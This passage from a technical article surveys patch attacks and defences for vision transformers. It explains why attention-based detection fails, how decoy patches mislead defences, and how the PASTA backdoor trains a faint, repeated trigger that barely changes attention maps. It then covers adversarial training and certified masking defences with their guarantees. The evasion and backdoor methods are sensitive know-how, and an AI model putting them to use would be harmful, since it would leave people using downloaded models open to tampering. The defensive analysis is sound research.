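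The dilemma is weaker in trained models, where normal attention sinks can cause false alarms. Moderate attention also accumulates across layers. By the same crude estimate as for capped weights, a patch that takes only 10% of every other token's attention in each of 12 layers supplies 46% of those tokens' final content.

A successful patch does not always stand out either. Gu and colleagues computed the gradient of the wrong label that DeiT-small gave to attacked images. The largest value in the image fell inside a 16-pixel patch 9.6% of the time and inside a 32-pixel patch 12.5% of the time, so a defender who masked the square with the largest gradient would usually have missed the patch.

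An attacker can also combine the patch that causes the error with a separately optimised decoy, which draws attention to harmless squares so that the defence masks them. This works with existing patch attacks unmodified, since the decoy only has to alter the ranking that the defence uses.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, took the quiet approach furthest, but with a more powerful attacker. Their attack is a backdoor: someone who controls the training teaches the model to output a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain trigger. The victim then downloads the finished model. The trigger is a faint pattern added to one 16×16 square, and training minimises

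L = L_clean + L_backdoor + α₁·L_attention + α₂·L_visible

The first two terms keep the model accurate on clean images and make the trigger work. L_attention is the distance between the attention maps of an image with and without the trigger, and L_visible is the size of the change in the pixels. Training alternates between a few updates of the trigger and a few updates of the model, so each can adapt to the other. Training also places the trigger in nine squares, after which the trigger works almost anywhere. On ImageNet, the trigger succeeded 97.7% of the time on average over all 196 squares, while accuracy on clean images fell from 77.3% to 73.4%.

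Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested a defence that puts a black square over the location with the most attention. The table compares their trigger with four others. BadNets uses a fixed pattern, and the next three are backdoors whose triggers maximise attention. The second column gives the distance between the clean and triggered attention maps on ImageNet, and the last two columns give the attack's success rate after that location is blocked.

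| Trigger | Change in attention map | Success, ten-class subset | Success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.69 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| BadViT | 8.89 | 52.0% | 98.4% |
| TrojViT | 6.21 | 94.8% | 99.4% |
| DBIA | 12.02 | 100% | 100% |
| PASTA, one square | 0.37 | 57.4% | 96.5% |
| PASTA, ten squares | – | 100% | 100% |

PASTA changes the attention map far less than the others, and it still works after blocking on ImageNet. The three triggers designed to attract attention also still work, so the test does not show that PASTA defeats the defence by changing attention less. DBIA's trigger is 48 pixels wide and may be too large to block. On the ten-class subset, blocking reduces the success rate of a single PASTA trigger from 98.7% to 57.4%. Either the trigger is often the most attended square, or the black square disrupts the backdoor even when it covers another part of the image.

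When the defender removed randomly chosen squares, the single trigger's success rate on the ten-class subset fell to 38.2%, while ten copies still succeeded 92.6% of the time. Liu, Qiao and colleagues make the attack more reliable by repeating the trigger instead of strengthening it, which detectors that look for one dominant token are not designed for.

The result rules out attention maps as a general test for tampering. It is weaker evidence about ordinary patches, because here the attacker trained the model to respond to a faint signal. Someone attacking a finished model cannot change how it responds, and may need a much more conspicuous token to produce the same error. The attention maps in *PASTA*'s visual comparison are also rollouts averaged over heads, and the averaging could hide a strong effect in a few heads.

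### Training on patched images

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right label despite a patch, so it does not depend on the patch looking unusual. Running a 250-step attack on each training image multiplies the computation needed for training by about 250, so defenders use weaker attacks, which may not prepare the model for stronger ones. In tests by Fu and colleagues, training on faint changes helped only partly.

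*PatchZero* (2023) combines adversarial training with detection. A separate network finds regions with the texture of a patch and paints them over before the image reaches the classifier. This network is trained in two stages to prepare it for attackers who know about it and try to deceive both it and the classifier.

*Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch* (2023) covers a small share of the squares, such as 10%, with noise and trains the attention layers to respond less to it. This takes less computation than optimising an attacker's patch. The noise hampers the model's predictions much more than ordinary corruptions do, but it is an imperfect substitute for an attacker's patch because it isn't optimised to match the queries.

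### Why a token the model never processes cannot capture a query

Certified defences prove that no patch up to a given size can change the label of a particular image. Their proofs do not depend on how the patch looks or how much attention it would draw. Suppose the model processes only a set S of tokens. The output for query i is then

oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)·vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ), with both sums over the tokens j in S

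If the patch lies entirely outside S, its keys and values don't appear in the formula, so its logit could be 10 or 10,000 without changing the result. However, the patch's tokens must be absent from every layer. If the model ignored them only in the later layers, other tokens would already have copied their content in the earlier ones.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so running the model once with some tokens removed is not enough. Certified defences run the model many times, leaving out a different part of the image each time, and combine the answers so that a few corrupted runs cannot change the result.

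PatchGuard (Xiang et al., 2020), which is unrelated to the anomaly detector of the same name, started from the same principle in convolutional networks. Each feature in its network depends on only a small window of the image. If the windows are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can reach at most 36 of the 676 features in a 224-pixel image. The defence then masks suspicious features and combines the rest. Global attention removes this limit, since a patch can influence every token after one layer. Defences for ViT restore the limit by controlling which tokens enter the model.

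Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, show the model one narrow band of the image at a time and take a vote. Suppose that a patch m pixels wide overlaps bands that are b pixels wide and start at every pixel. It then touches m + b − 1 bands. Each touched band could switch its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which changes the difference by two votes. The label is therefore safe if

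votes for first class − votes for second class > 2(m + b − 1)

A 32-pixel patch can change 50 of the 224 votes when the bands are 19 pixels wide, so the leading class needs a margin of more than 100 votes. A vote of 165 to 59 would be enough.

Transformers suit this method because they work well on mostly masked images and can skip the hidden tokens instead of processing blank ones. A 19-pixel band usually touches 28 of the 196 tokens. If computation is proportional to the number of tokens, the 224 runs take about as much as 35 ordinary runs. Starting a band at every tenth pixel reduces this to about four ordinary runs, and reduces the number of votes the patch can affect roughly in proportion.

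A band contains only 8.5% of the image, which makes classification hard. *PatchCensor* (2021) instead uses attention masks to hide a small region and keep the rest. It runs the model with a 3×3-token mask in each of the 144 possible positions. A 32-pixel patch touches at most three rows and three columns of tokens, so at least one mask covers it. If every run gives the same label, the model also gives that label without the patch. If the runs disagree, the defence can raise an alarm, but the disagreement does not show which label is right.

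PatchCleanser can recover the right answer by using two rounds of masks:

1. It classifies the image under each mask in turn and returns the label if all the runs agree.
2. If they disagree, it takes each run that differs from the majority and adds every mask as a second one. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label survives, it returns the majority label.

The defence certifies an image if the model labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose mask M covers the patch. The model then gives the right label with M applied, whatever second mask the defence adds. If another mask gives a wrong label, adding M changes it to the right one, so the defence rejects a wrong minority label. It cannot return a wrong majority label either, because the right label from M would then be in the minority and the defence would accept it in the second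 round.

With 36 masks, an image on which all runs agree needs 36 runs, and certifying it takes 666. The procedure works with any classifier, and most of the image stays visible in each run. *STRAP-ViT* lists these accuracies for ImageNet, with a 32×32 patch that covers 2% of the image:

| Certified defence | What the model sees in each run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT-B | A narrow band | 39% |
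| Chen and colleagues' 2022 version of smoothing | A narrow band, with adapted training and attention | 41.7% |
| PatchCleanser | The image without one or two masked regions | 62.1% |

The same comparison puts STRAP-ViT ahead with 78.8%, but that is its accuracy against one existing attack, and a better attack could lower it. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a lower bound that holds for every possible 32-pixel patch, including one that captures every query in every head. The comparison dates from 2026, but its certified results come from papers published in 2021 and 2022.

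The guarantees also don't apply to patches larger than the certified size, and most cover only one patch. *PatchCensor* would need to test pairs of masks to handle two patches, which would raise the number of runs from 144 to more than 10,000. A certificate would hold against a single PASTA trigger, even in a backdoored model, because one of the masked runs never processes the trigger, but it would not cover ten copies scattered across the image.
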